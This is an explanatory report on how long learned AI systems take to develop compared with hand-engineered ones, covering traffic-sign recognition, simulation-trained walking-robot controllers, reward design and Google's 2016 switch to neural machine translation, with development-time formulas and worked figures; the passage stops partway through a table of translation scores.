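# How quickly learned AI systems can be developed compared with manually engineered systems

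## Building a system by hand and building it by training

Engineers can make a computer do a job by writing down how to do it, or by collecting examples of the job done correctly and having a program adjust its own settings until its output matches them. A *hand-engineered system* gets its behaviour from rules, equations or parameters that people wrote and tuned. A *learned system* gets its behaviour mainly from parameters that a computer fitted to data or found by trial and error, though nearly every learned system in use also contains a good deal of hand-written code.

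A recurring forecast in writing about AI is that once machines collect the data, label it and run the training with little human help, a team will build in months what used to take engineers years. Whether this is right depends on what counts as building and on how much of the work those steps made up before they were automated.

### One stop sign, two methods

An engineer who writes a stop-sign recogniser by hand turns the sign's appearance into a series of steps. Her program picks out the red pixels in a photograph, groups neighbouring ones into patches, traces the outline of each patch and checks for eight roughly equal sides. She has to choose thresholds for how red the pixels must be and how equal the sides must be. When she tries the program on some photographs, it misses a faded sign at dusk. She loosens the threshold for red, but the program then accepts a shop awning as a stop sign,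 so she adds a rule about awnings.

The first version of a system is quick to build, and handling the exceptions takes the rest of the time. Stop signs, for example, come in many sizes and configurations, and weather, trees and people hide them, according to *Tesla Fast Tracking Full Self-Driving Development With Advanced Neural Net Training Techniques*, CleanTechnica's account of a talk by Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI.

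An engineer who trains a stop-sign recogniser starts with a neural network instead of a written description of the sign. The network is a program that computes an answer from an image's pixels through many steps of simple arithmetic, each using adjustable numbers called weights. She gives it photographs labelled with the right answers. After each photograph, the training procedure measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. If the finished network misses signs behind branches, she finds more photographs of such signs and trains it again. Tesla did this on a large scale by programming cars on the road to detect likely stop signs and send back images, and it collected about 10,000 this way.

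### The steps of the learned pipeline

Software-engineering descriptions of this work, such as the one in *Investigating Issues that Lead to Code Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2025), have nine phases, from requirements to monitoring the system in use. For timing, seven steps are enough: set-up, data collection, labelling, training, evaluation, repetition and validation. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public competition, is a well-documented case similar to the stop-sign example. *Man vs. Computer*, by Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, describes it from the drives that collected the data to the signs that were misread.

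During set-up, the team decides what the system must recognise and how well, picks the camera, and prepares the annotation software and the network. Then it collects data. The German organisers drove around in daylight and kept about ten hours of video, recorded in March, October and November 2010. *Automated data collection* means gathering training examples without a person producing each one. The examples can come from a fleet of customers' cars, a simulator, or *self-play*, in which a program plays games against itself. *Teleoperation*, where a person steers a robot remotely, often to record demonstrations for training, does not qualify, because each hour of data takes at least an hour of a person's work.

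Labelling attaches the correct answer to each example. The organisers had 144,769 labelled images of 2,416 physical signs. They discarded the rare types and kept only 30 frames of each remaining sign, because consecutive frames from a slow car are nearly identical, which left 51,840 images in 43 classes. *Assessing the Use of AutoML for Data-Driven Software Engineering* (2023) calls labelling a "time-intensive task", and *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) cites several studies that found that data preparation, the wider stage of getting data into usable shape, was the longest part of the workflow. In *automatic labelling*, a program, a model or a sensor labels the examples. *Reinforcement learning* needs no labelled examples. People instead write a *reward function*, a formula that gives the computer's behaviour a numerical reward, and the computer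 learns by trial and error to maximise that reward.

The winning entry, a committee of 25 networks that averaged their answers, took little time to train. Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012), in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, report 37 hours on four graphics cards, while Stallkamp and colleagues, counting two hours for each network, give about 50. For the harder task of recognising 3,755 Chinese characters, Cireşan and colleagues estimated that training a network would have taken more than a year without their fast graphics-card code, and a few days with it. Training was once the slow step, but hardware and good code shortened it enough that other steps now cause the delay.

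Evaluation measures the trained network's accuracy on examples that were not in its training data. The organisers kept all images of each physical sign in the same part of the data so that the test would not contain near-copies of the training images. The committee named 99.46% of the test signs correctly, compared with 99.22% for the best human tester and 98.84% for the average one. A simple classifier using hand-designed descriptions of edges scored 95.68%, making about eight times as many errors as the committee. This is good evidence that learned features give higher accuracy than hand-designed ones, but it is no evidence about development speed, because the simple classifier was trained on the same labelled images.

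The first result is rarely good enough, so the team repeats the process. Between the online round and the final, the winners dropped one type of network, added more of another and introduced four ways of adjusting image contrast. Even then, a single diamond-shaped right-of-way sign, so overexposed that its yellow centre had vanished, caused more than 15% of the remaining errors. Other groups continued the work for years, and the best network listed in *MicronNet* (2018) reached 99.7%. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy called this kind of work a "march of nines". Each additional nine of reliability takes roughly the same amount of work, so going from 99% to 99.9% takes about as much as going from 90% to 99%. This is a rule of thumb from his five years at Tesla, not a measured law, but it explains why the number of repetitions is so hard to predict.

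Finally, *validation* is the testing that shows a finished system is good or safe enough to use. (Machine-learning practitioners also use the word for a batch of held-back data, which this report covers under evaluation.) Validation can be fairly light for ordinary software. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an interview study with practitioners, describes teams that release a new model to a growing percentage of users and keep records so that they can undo the change. A recogniser that makes a car brake needs much more testing. The German competition was a much narrower test. It used daytime pictures that the organisers had already cropped around the sign, and a benchmark for finding signs in a full camera image was still in preparation. Cireşan and colleagues also calculated that their committee could make just one error on the test set if it gave no answer for 6.67% of the images,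 but someone would then have to decide what a car should do at those signs.

### What counts as the time taken

*Development time* is the calendar time from the decision to build a system until it does its job at the required standard. *Training time* is the time one training run takes on its computers. In the German case, the training run took about two days, while the recording alone took about eight months. A system that a company trained over a weekend may therefore have taken much longer to develop.

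Labelling photographs can take many hours of staff time but few weeks, because a team can pay many people online to share the work. *Microsoft COCO* (2014), a widely used collection of everyday photographs, needed labels on more than 2.5 million objects. The first stage, which only established what kinds of object each picture contained, took about 20,000 worker hours, and *Semantic Segmentation based Scene Understanding in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives the total as over 70,000. One person working 40 hours a week would need more than 33 years for that, while a thousand people could in principle finish within two weeks. Automatic labelling may therefore save a rich team a lot in wages but very little calendar time. Adding people doesn't shorten other steps, such as collecting pictures of November roads, which can't start until November.

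Development time also depends on which start and end dates are chosen. By different choices, self-driving took a few years, took several decades, or is still unfinished. When Patel asked Karpathy why it had taken a decade, Karpathy rejected the premise. A Carnegie Mellon University truck drove itself in a demonstration in 1986, and Karpathy had a faultless ride in an early Waymo car around 2014. He still considers the job unfinished, because by self-driving he means cars so widespread that people no longer need a licence.

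Small projects have the same problem. A team that downloads the German images today starts with data that other people collected and labelled in 2010. Comparing its two weeks of work with the five years spent on a hand-engineered rival is worthless if those five years include inventing the method. In a fair comparison, both projects start with the same existing tools and data and end when they meet the same standard. The time needed to build a system by hand is also changing, because *coding agents*, AI systems that write, run and correct software over many steps with little human help, can now do part of the programming.

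### A formula for development time

With these distinctions in place, the development time D of a learned system is roughly

D = S + n(C + L + T + E) + V

where S is the set-up, n the number of cycles, and C, L, T and E the time that collection, labelling, training and evaluation take in each cycle. V is the validation at the end. All of them are calendar times.

In an invented example, a team spends 8 weeks on set-up. It then needs four cycles, each with 3 weeks of data collection, 8 of labelling, 1 of training and 2 of evaluation. Validation takes another 26 weeks. The team later automates labelling and then collection, cutting each to half a week per cycle.

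| | C | L | T | E | One cycle | Four cycles | S + V | Total D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People collect and label | 3 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 14 | 56 | 34 | 90 |
| Automatic labelling | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 6.5 | 26 | 34 | 60 |
| Automated collection as well | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 34 | 50 |

Labelling became sixteen times faster and collection six times faster, but the whole project became less than twice as fast. Validation rose from 29% of the total time to 52%, although it takes no longer than before. Even if collection, labelling and training took no time, the project would still need 42 weeks for set-up, four evaluations and validation. The steps that nobody has automated limit how much faster the project can get. Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes applies the same reasoning to science. If AI could do 99% of the work research requires but could not, for example, get regulatory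 clearance for an experiment, the last 1% might hold up everything else.

In real projects, steps overlap, and a failed validation sends a team back for more cycles. The number of cycles, n, is the hardest term to predict, because teams are tempted to run more of them when each is quick, often for good reason. With the four-week cycles of the last row, running fourteen instead of four would bring the total back to exactly 90 weeks, though the team would presumably have a better system. A hand-engineered recogniser in the same car needs validation too, so a large V narrows the relative gap between the two methods, whichever is quicker to build.

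### Where the forecast comes from

Karpathy's essay *Software 2.0*, dated November 2017 on his website, helped spread the expectation that learning would displace hand-written code. In his analogy, the dataset is the source code of a learned system, and training compiles it into a working program. Most of the programming then consists of collecting, cleaning and labelling data, which he argued is much easier for many real problems than writing the program explicitly. He expected this shift wherever repeated evaluation is possible and takes little time or money. This condition holds for the game of Go, but much less well for a self-driving car that has to be proven on public roads.

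Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) draws on seventy years of AI research. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers built their own knowledge into their programs, which helped at first. Progress then levelled off, and search and learning, general methods that exploit growing computing power, overtook those programs. The essay describes contests that ran for decades, so I think people who cite it as if it were about speed of development misread its timescale. Sutton grants that built-in knowledge "always helps in the short term", which somewhat favours writing the rules by hand for a team with a deadline next year.

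Industry shares this expectation. The robot maker 1X announced in *robot [ roh-bot ] (noun)* (2024) that its progress was "no longer constrained by how fast we can write code", because its robots learned every skill in its latest video from data. The people who gathered the data also trained the skills, so they found out quickly whether they had enough. This shortens the cycle of gathering data and training, though people still gathered the data.

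In its strong form, the forecast is that automating a new task will take hours. In this scenario, driverless cars become reliable enough to sell in large numbers, and their makers adapt the software to other machines. The revenue pays for shared components for recognising objects or planning movements, which improve with data from every robot that uses them. Someone who wants to automate a new task then supplies a recording of a person doing it, rents a few hundred ready-made modules and has a working system the same day. The forecast covers factories, farms, mines, warehouses and most cleaning and building work, on the grounds that a computer can simulate such tasks and score the outcome.

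In the formula, shared software reduces S, the recording replaces most of C, and the simulator's scores replace L and much of E. A related argument, that better algorithms would need only months of data, also concerns C. But the forecast counts hours only from the point when the shared software exists, so it excludes the years spent building that software. It also makes no allowance for V.

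## Walking robots: controllers designed by engineers and controllers trained in simulation

Walking robots provide the closest thing to a matched comparison of the two methods, because researchers at ETH Zurich ran both a hand-engineered and a learned controller on the same robot and estimated the time spent on much of the work. The robot, ANYmal, is roughly the size of a dog, weighs about 32 kg and has three motorised joints in each of its four legs. A controller is the program that reads the robot's sensors and sends commands to its twelve joints many times a second.

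Walking robots are also a good test of the forecast. A simulator generates the practice data and a reward function scores it, so nobody has to collect or label examples of walking, whereas much of the work on grasping and handling objects requires people to do this. If automating these steps is enough to cut development time from years to months, the development times of walking controllers should show it.

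### How engineers write a walking controller

*Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) explains that the usual hand-engineered design splits walking into modules. One module treats the robot as a heavy point on a weightless leg and calculates where the next foot should land. Another plans the foot's path to that spot. A tracking module then drives the joints so that the foot follows this path, pushing harder the further the foot is from it. The modules exchange physical quantities, such as a foot's path or the height of the body, so an engineer can tune each module separately.

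Engineers have to retune these controllers because the models behind them are simplified. Treating the robot as a heavy point on a weightless leg is fairly accurate while it stays upright and moves gently. Engineers therefore keep each module within that range, so the robot accelerates slowly and can't swing its legs fast. A new robot has different masses and motors, so the old settings no longer fit, and climbing may need quite different modules from running. Hwangbo and colleagues write that highly trained engineers spend months on this for every new robot, or even every new manoeuvre, but they give this as a description of the field and did not measure the time.

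*Model predictive control* replaces some of the fixed steps with calculation. The controller uses a mathematical model of the robot to predict what different commands would do over the next moment. It picks the commands that best meet the goals and limits that engineers wrote down, carries out the first of them, reads the sensors and starts again. The model has to be simple so that the calculation finishes quickly enough to control the robot as it moves, and most versions consider only contact between the feet and the ground.

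Engineers at Boston Dynamics designed a controller for the four-legged robot Spot. Boston Dynamics reports that the controller evaluated dozens of predictions in under a millisecond, each with a different pattern of steps, and used a scoring system to choose among them. The robots walked for hundreds of hours between falls. But when engineers changed the scoring to prevent one kind of fall, they risked making the robot perform worse in other situations.

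### Training ANYmal in a simulator

Trial and error on a physical robot typically takes weeks or months, and a half-trained robot can move chaotically enough to be dangerous. Hwangbo and colleagues therefore trained their controller in a simulator, which had to model ANYmal accurately enough for the controller to work on the real robot.

ANYmal's rigid parts were fairly easy to model. Its limbs turn on good ball bearings, so standard equations of mechanics describe them well. The team took the masses from the robot's design files, which leave out cables and electronics, so they expected errors of up to about 20%. To allow for this, they trained the controller on 30 versions of the robot with slightly different masses, centers of mass and joint positions.

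The motors were harder to model, because each joint contains an electric motor, a gearbox and a spring, and several layers of software stand between a command and the resulting torque, or twisting force. An earlier model, built from equations that engineers wrote for all of this, has nearly a hundred parameters. Hwangbo and colleagues instead trained a small neural network. To collect data, they made the feet trace waves of varying height and speed while someone disturbed the robot by hand. They recorded each of the twelve joints 400 times a second, so less than four minutes of this gave more than a million examples. The robot's torque measurements served as the labels, so no one had to label the data by hand. On examples held back from training, the network's average error was 0.74 newton metres, compared with 3.55 for a model that assumed a perfect motor.

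The robot needed this network to walk. The team also trained controllers with the perfect-motor model and with an analytical model that they had tuned for more than a week. With these controllers, the real robot could not take a single step without falling.

For the training itself, the team wrote a reward function, and the computer adjusted the controller, another small network, to maximise the expected value of

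r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at time step t, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For walking, γ was 0.9988, so a reward's weight halves with every 5.77 seconds of delay.

The reward function gave credit for moving at the commanded speed and penalised waste, such as high torque. Simulated robots move unnaturally when the penalties are light and learn to stand still when they are heavy. The team therefore multiplied the penalties by a factor that started at 0.3 and rose towards 1, so that the robot learned to walk first and to walk efficiently later. Each round of training raised the factor to the power 0.997, which would bring it to about 0.94 after 1,000 rounds.

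Training the simulated robot to walk took four hours on a desktop computer with one graphics card and covered nine days of simulated practice. Training it to get up after a fall took eleven hours and covered 79 simulated days. The team then copied the finished networks onto the real robot's onboard computer. The robot got up on the first attempt. After the team relaxed the limits on joint speed, it righted itself from all nine poses they tried, one of them nearly upside down. The team got these results on the second day of experiments with the real robot.

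### Months against days

Hwangbo and colleagues give these estimates for the two ways of working:

| Work | By hand | By training |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the motors | At least three weeks | Under 4 minutes of recording, then often less than a day of tuning |
| Walking | Typically months | About two days of reward design, with 4 hours for a full training run |
| Getting up after a fall | None on a comparable robot, to the team's knowledge | About a week, with 11 hours for a full training run |

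Developing the getting-up behavior took longer, mainly because safety is hard to express as a formula. The team had to adjust the reward function several times to prevent hard impacts, fast-swinging legs and collisions with fragile parts, and the person doing this had never worked with a real robot. The two-day figure for walking applies to someone who understands both the task and reinforcement learning. Each training run takes four hours, so one computer can complete at most twelve full runs in two days, which limits how many reward functions a person can try.

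The learned controller also performed better. The team gave it and the best existing controller for ANYmal the same random speed commands for 30 seconds. The learned controller missed the commanded speed by 0.143 metres per second on average, and the older one by 0.231. (The paper reports that the older controller's error was about 95% higher, but the averages above give 62%.) The learned controller also used about 30% less torque and 20% less mechanical power. Another network, trained for speed, reached 1.5 metres per second, beating the robot's previous record of 1.2. Dario Bellicoso worked on both the older controller and the 2019 paper, which makes it less likely that the team set up the older controller badly.

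In their conclusion, Hwangbo and colleagues contrast controllers trained "in a few hours" with ones "designed and tuned over many years". This compares training time with development time, since the few hours exclude the work of designing the reward and building the simulator and the robot. ANYmal's designers had published a description of the robot by 2016, and the code that simulates contact with the ground, which Hwangbo and colleagues call key to their work, came from one of their own earlier projects. Even the quick motor model depends on equipment for measuring torque and logging data, and a laboratory without that equipment would spend a good part of the development time setting it up.

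A fairer comparison is the time needed to add one manoeuvre to a robot that a laboratory already has. If "months" means three months, and the learned controller takes a week including tests on the robot, training is about thirteen times as fast. The learned controller's better performance makes this large gain hard to dismiss, but the estimate relies on the recollections of people who were proposing the faster method.

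### From hours of training to minutes

Hwangbo and colleagues expected development time to keep falling as computers improved, because all the tuning happened in simulation. Training time, at least, did fall. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues trained ANYmal to walk on flat ground in under four minutes, and over slopes, stairs and obstacles in under twenty (*Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). Earlier learned controllers for difficult ground had taken 12 to 120 hours to train.

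Most earlier simulators ran on a computer's main processor, which could handle only a limited number of robots at once and had to keep sending data to the graphics card for the learning. Rudin and colleagues did both jobs on the graphics card and simulated 4,096 robots side by side. The number of examples behind each adjustment of the network is

B = number of robots × steps per robot

where a step is a fiftieth of a second. With 24 steps for each robot, B was 98,304. Adding robots shortens training only up to a point, because for the same B each robot then takes fewer steps between adjustments. Below about 25 steps, or half a second of walking, the computer could not learn effectively which actions had paid off. The full 1,500 adjustments gave the simulated robots about 34 days of walking between them.

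Robots moved between levels of difficulty automatically, as in a computer game, so nobody had to decide when they were ready for stairs. A robot that walked off the edge of its square moved up to taller steps or a steeper slope, and one that covered less than half its target distance moved down a level.

This set-up also transferred to other robots with much less work than a modular controller would need. For an older ANYmal, and for one carrying an arm that added about 20% to its weight, the team retrained the network without changing the reward function. The smaller Unitree A1 needed different motor settings, lower torque penalties and a different default posture. The two-legged Cassie needed an additional reward for standing on one foot. These other robots walked only in simulation, so the saving covers only the work before hardware tests.

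Humanoid robots have more joints to coordinate, and training them to handle real floors and pushes usually still took hours. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) cut this to 15 minutes on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. Their algorithms reuse earlier practice data instead of discarding it after each update to the controller, which helps when the simulator is the slow part.

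Seo and colleagues also simplified the reward function. They used fewer than ten terms, mainly for following the commanded speed, lifting the feet to the right height, keeping the torso upright and moving smoothly. Designs for humanoids often have 20 or more, each with a weight that someone must tune. The same terms worked for both the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1 humanoids. With fewer weights to adjust, a developer needs fewer runs, which may save more time than shortening each run. However, the 15 minutes covers one run and excludes the careful tuning the team had already done to find its settings.

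### Why hardware tests still set the pace

A simulator never matches the real robot exactly. Seo and colleagues describe how developers train a controller, run it on the robot and discover a delay or sensor error that the simulator left out. The developers then correct the simulator and train again, repeating the cycle until the robot walks reliably. Faster training shortens only one part of each cycle, because someone still has to run the robot, work out why it stumbled and sometimes repair it.

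Rudin and colleagues had this problem with ANYmal's terrain map. In simulation, they added random errors of up to 10 cm to the terrain heights that the controller received. Even so, the height map that the real robot built from its laser scanner was poor enough to cause trouble at high speed, so they capped the commanded speed at 0.6 metres per second, compared with 0.75 in the simulated tests. Another 20-minute training run in the same simulator would not have solved the problem.

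The common remedy is *domain randomisation*, which varies properties such as friction and mass during training so that the real robot falls somewhere within the range. The 30 versions of ANYmal are an example. The method can vary only what the simulator contains. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* that many simulators leave out or oversimplify details such as how joint friction changes with speed. To cover errors that nobody had anticipated, they used randomly generated neural networks to disturb the joint torques of a simulated 100 kg humanoid. The real robot then handled rough ground better than it did with existing methods. The need for such work in 2026 suggests that moving from simulation to hardware is still far from routine.

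Companies now describe this cycle as taking days. On Boston Dynamics' website, Rodriguez, Rozen-Levy and Kamidi describe how they trained the humanoid Atlas to lift a small fridge and carry it across a room. They started with a simple animation of the movement, then wrote rewards for staying close to it and keeping hold of the fridge. Simulated robots practised for millions of hours on many graphics cards. When the simulation looked good, they tested the real robot and used the results to adjust the training. They trained with loads of 50 to 70 pounds (23 to 32 kg), and the real robot managed a fridge of more than 100 pounds (45 kg).

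The company aims to train and deploy a new behaviour "in as little as a day". Rodriguez and colleagues say the fridge behaviour "wasn't quite that quick", but was faster than they had expected. This is weak evidence about speed, because they don't give the number of days or a success rate, and they work for the company that sells the robot. They also say the team can train a controller one day and test it on the robot the next, and with one hardware test a day, it hardly matters whether training takes fifteen minutes or eight hours.

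This pace also depends on earlier engineering. Atlas uses only two types of actuator in its body, both chosen partly because they are easy to simulate accurately. According to the account, hardware designers, repair technicians and robot operators also contributed, along with the people who train the controllers. Boston Dynamics spent years on set-up (S in the formula for development time) to make each later cycle short.

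### Writing the reward function

Learning moves much of the manual work from the controller to the reward function. Rudin and colleagues used a reward function with nine terms, and the simulated robot always learned to trot on its own. But it often dragged a leg or held its body too high or too low, so the team had to tune the weights of the terms to get a controller fit for the real robot. This resembles tuning the modules of a manually engineered controller, although each trial now takes minutes of computing instead of a session with the robot.

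*Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (Khandelwal and Gupta, 2026) describes such tuning in detail. Khandelwal and Gupta set the broad goals, and a coding agent that used Anthropic's Claude did most of the remaining work on a simulated four-legged robot. The agent ran more than 70 experiments in fourteen batches. Many early runs froze, and the problem was not traced to boxes and stairs in the simulated terrain until the sixth batch. Harsh penalties then made the robots collapse at once. The best speed error fell from 0.38 in the third batch to 0.263 in the twelfth, and the last two batches did not improve it.

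A person or agent tuning the reward has to watch more than the total score. In one of the later runs, larger weights on following the commanded speed raised the total reward from 153 to 174, but the robot followed the commands less accurately. The total rose because the weights were larger. Khandelwal and Gupta did not have a person do the same job for comparison, so their record shows how many repetitions reward tuning can take but not how much calendar time an agent saves.

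Language models can also write the reward function. In Eureka (2023), a language model proposes 16 reward functions, the computer trains a controller with each, and the model revises the best one, for five rounds. Someone must still supply a measure of success to decide which controller is best. Nayak, Parameswaran and colleagues (2026), in *MimicAgent*, tested Eureka on seven skills for four-legged robots, two for a robot with feet and five for one with wheels on its legs. They wrote the measure of success for each wheeled skill by hand, but the controllers Eureka produced still rarely learned to leave the ground.

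Their alternative is to have coding agents write a rough example of the movement and then train the robot to imitate it, as the Atlas team did with an animation. In a survey of 57 people, respondents judged that the resulting movements matched the written instructions better than Eureka's on five of the seven skills named in the comparison. Eureka clearly won on one, a side-to-side turn that gradually diminishes. On the real robot, three of five skills succeeded in every trial, and the other two each failed once in five trials.

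Producing the example animation faster would save little more time. The agents took 1.1 to 3.6 minutes per movement, and a person using a purpose-built animation tool took 2.6 to 14.5 minutes. Training then took more than six hours on eight graphics cards, followed by a further stage to prepare the controller for the real robot. Automating the animation therefore saved at most 13 minutes per skill. Replacing the reward tuning probably saved much more, since Nayak and colleagues say the tuning takes hours of "graduate student descent", but they did not measure it.

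Training by imitation still required a good reward function. Four of 51 trained skills failed, all of them jumps or turns on the spot. Nayak and colleagues calculated that a robot whose body stayed still while its legs made the right movements would have received 96.5% to 99.3% of the full reward. The formula people had written therefore gave almost no extra reward for jumping.

*From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) describes a different division of work, in which the language models GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6 propose the form of the reward in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must be true and when. The method then uses recordings of expert movement to set the reward's numerical values and remove rules that the expert regularly breaks. So far, it has worked only in simulation, so its effect on the slow part of the cycle is unknown.

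### Controllers that need no training run

Fast simulators have helped the other side too. Alvarez-Padilla, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Whole-Body Control of Legged Robots with Model-Predictive Path Integral Control*, made a real Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, walk, climb a box and push another one without training anything. A hundred times a second, their controller simulates 30 slightly different sequences of movement for the next 0.4 seconds and gives each a cost, such as distance from the goal. It then averages the sequences, with weights

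wₙ = exp(−(Lₙ − Lₘᵢₙ)/λ) / Σₖ exp(−(Lₖ − Lₘᵢₙ)/λ)

where Lₙ is the cost of sequence n and Lₘᵢₙ the lowest cost among the 30. If λ is small, the robot follows the cheapest sequence almost exclusively, and a larger λ blends in more of the others.

To get a different behaviour, an engineer changes the cost function and tries it immediately. The robot pushed a box with its shoulder or kicked it, though nobody had specified these methods. It brought the box to a goal straight ahead in nine of ten attempts, and to one off to the side in six of ten.

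This approach needs no training time but still requires most of the manual work. Alvarez-Padilla and colleagues wrote the cost function by hand and tuned the controller's settings, and the robot walked much more robustly when they also gave it a hand-designed gait to follow. The robot also relied on a motion-capture system to locate it and on a powerful workstation, connected by cable, to run the simulations. A trained network needs far less computing power to control a robot. ANYmal's took 25 millionths of a second per decision on one processor thread.

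In *Control of Legged Robots using Model Predictive Optimized Path Integral*, Keshavarz, Ramirez-Serrano and Khadiv (2025) refined the method by drawing the samples in three rounds, each guided by the best samples from the previous round. With this change, a simulated Go1 climbed a flight of stairs in 30 seconds instead of 53. They argue that reinforcement learning requires significant effort on reward functions and that randomising the simulator is "entirely ad hoc and task dependent". Their own controller also has a hand-written cost function, and it has not yet been tested with the errors that occur on a real robot.

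Many working robots combine engineered and learned controllers. ANYmal's learned controllers choose a target position for each joint, and a simple hand-written controller converts that position into torque. On Spot, Boston Dynamics kept the predictive controller for the part of walking it handled well and trained a network for the part of the strategy that was hard to program. With this change, Spot no longer had to run dozens of predictions at once, and it fell less often on slippery and irregular ground.

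The new controller needed thousands of hours of simulated and real running before its release to customers. The company compared it with the old controller in hundreds of simulated situations and then on a fleet of its own robots, which walk day and night, indoors and outdoors, for more than 2,000 hours a week in total. When a robot falls, engineers try to recreate the fall in simulation and add it to the training or the tests.

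A robot that rarely falls takes a long time to test. If Spot fell once every 300 hours, the fleet would record about seven falls a week. A controller that halved the rate would cut this to three or four, and the company would need several weeks to be reasonably sure that the difference wasn't luck. A laboratory with a single robot would need about twelve times as long, even if it could train the controller in 15 minutes.

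## Translation and weather forecasting: learned services built on existing archives

Google Translate's engineers and Europe's weather forecasters had large archives that people had built up over many years, mostly for other purposes, whereas developers of walking robots get their practice data from a simulator. In both fields, a learned system outperformed one that engineers had refined for a decade or more, and it went into service within two years of the decision to build it. Whether other projects can expect the same speed depends on how much work the existing archives saved.

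### Translating phrase by phrase

Google launched Translate in 2006 using phrase-based statistical translation. The program split a sentence into words and short phrases, looked each one up in a very large table of translations, and then applied rules to correct the word endings and rearrange the result. It translated each phrase largely without regard to the others, which often garbled the sentence. *The Great A.I. Awakening* (Lewis-Kraus, 2016), a New York Times Magazine article, describes how Jun Rekimoto, a professor in Tokyo, translated the opening of a Hemingway story into Japanese and had Google translate it back. The old system's version included "Whether the leopard had what the demand at that altitude". The neural system that replaced it produced "No one has ever explained what leopard wanted at that altitude".

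The old system was already partly learned. A computer had compiled its phrase table from statistics on human translations, such as the bilingual records of the Canadian Parliament. Hundreds of engineers had written the code around the table over ten years, and the service used about 150 separate models. The neural system learned much more of the job, which left engineers much less to write.

### Translating whole sentences

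*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster et al., 2016) describes a network with three parts. An encoder reads the whole sentence and turns each word into a list of numbers that also reflects the words around it. A decoder writes the translation one piece at a time. Before each piece, an attention network weights the encoded words by their relevance to that piece. The pieces can be smaller than words ("feud" becomes "fe" and "ud"), so the system can handle rare or unseen words.

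The probability of a translation Y, made up of the pieces y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, for a source sentence X is

P(Y | X) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | y₁, X) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, X) × …

Training adjusts the model's weights to make human-written translations more probable. Each translated sentence in the archive is therefore already a labeled training example.

Engineers still had to write some of the rules. Each extra piece multiplies the probability by another number below 1, so a program that simply picks the most probable translation prefers short ones. Early neural systems also left out parts of the sentence. Wu and colleagues therefore ranked the candidates by

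score = log P(Y | X) / ((5 + |Y|) / 6)^α + coverage term

where |Y| is the number of pieces. The coverage term lowers the score when some source words have received little attention, and a second setting, β, controls its strength. The team tried a range of values and chose 0.2 for both α and β. On one test set, this raised the BLEU score, an automatic measure of how closely a translation matches human ones, from 30.3 to 31.4.

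### Nine months from decision to launch

In February 2016, Jeff Dean and Greg Corrado of Google Brain, the company's neural-network group, proposed the new system to Macduff Hughes, the head of Translate. Hughes thought it might take three years, and Dean said they could do it by the end of the year. A month later, the first direct comparison on English and French showed a gain of seven BLEU points, at a time when specialists considered a gain of two outstanding. Hughes's team had gained less than half as much in four years. In mid-March, Hughes stopped all work on the old system.

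Google gave the new system to 10% of its Chinese-to-English users in early September. On 27 September, *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* (Le and Schuster, 2016) announced that the system now handled all Chinese-to-English translation in the mobile and web apps, about 18 million translations a day. By mid-November it covered translation between English and eight other languages. Lewis-Kraus puts this nine months after the February decision. Google planned to add the rest of its hundred or so languages over the following year.

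Training took little of the nine months. A basic English-to-French model needed about six days on 96 graphics processors. The engineers also had to clean the data. Their archive contained about 97 million distinct English "words", and only around 160,000 remained after they removed misspellings, emoticons and duplicates. Many users typed fragments instead of sentences, so the team had to prepare the network for those too. One model started leaving out every number in a sentence for no apparent reason.

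Speed was an even bigger problem. In February, the network took ten seconds to translate a ten-word sentence. Google delayed translations for a small share of users and found that they didn't notice when one took five times as long as usual, but did notice when it took eight times as long. To translate fast enough, the team needed Google's new custom chips, tensor processing units, which didn't work properly at first. Yonghui Wu and a hardware engineer spent two months finding out why. In the paper's speed test, one of these chips translated 3.4 times as fast as a machine with two ordinary processors.

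Google saved calendar time by paying to run many experiments at once, rather than by running fewer. Within ten days of asking, the team had 2,000 more graphics processors, and by April it had grown from three people to more than 30. At least 20 of them were running week-long experiments at any given time, and the team ran hundreds in all. Three hundred such experiments would take nearly six years one after another, but fifteen weeks if twenty ran at a time. A smaller company with the same data and idea would have needed much longer.

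The nine months also exclude the earlier research. In September 2014, Quoc Le of Google Brain and two colleagues published a network that could translate, although it did poorly on sentences of more than about seven words. Mike Schuster then spent two years turning it into something Google could use. Two engineers joined him in autumn 2015, and they needed two months to reproduce Le's results on new software. The work took 26 months from the publication of Le's paper, still much less than the five or more years that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had expected in 2014.

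Google later replaced this network with a design based largely on the transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, and then with its Gemini language models.

### How Google measured the improvement

Wu and colleagues report that the new system made about 60% fewer translation errors than the old one, but nobody counted errors. For each language pair, they took 500 random sentences from Wikipedia and news sites. People fluent in both languages saw the old system's translation, the new system's and a human translator's side by side, and gave each a score from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). The reported reduction matches

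(neural score − phrase-based score) / (human score − phrase-based score)

which is the share of the gap between the old system and human translators that the new system closed.

| Direction | Gap closed | Human | Neural | Phrase-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 87% | 5.504 | 5.428 | 4.885 |
| French to English | 83% | 5.404 | 5.343 | 5.046 |
| English to French | 64% | 5.496 | 5.295 | 4.932 |
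| Spanish to English | 63% | 5.372 | 5.187 | 4.872 |
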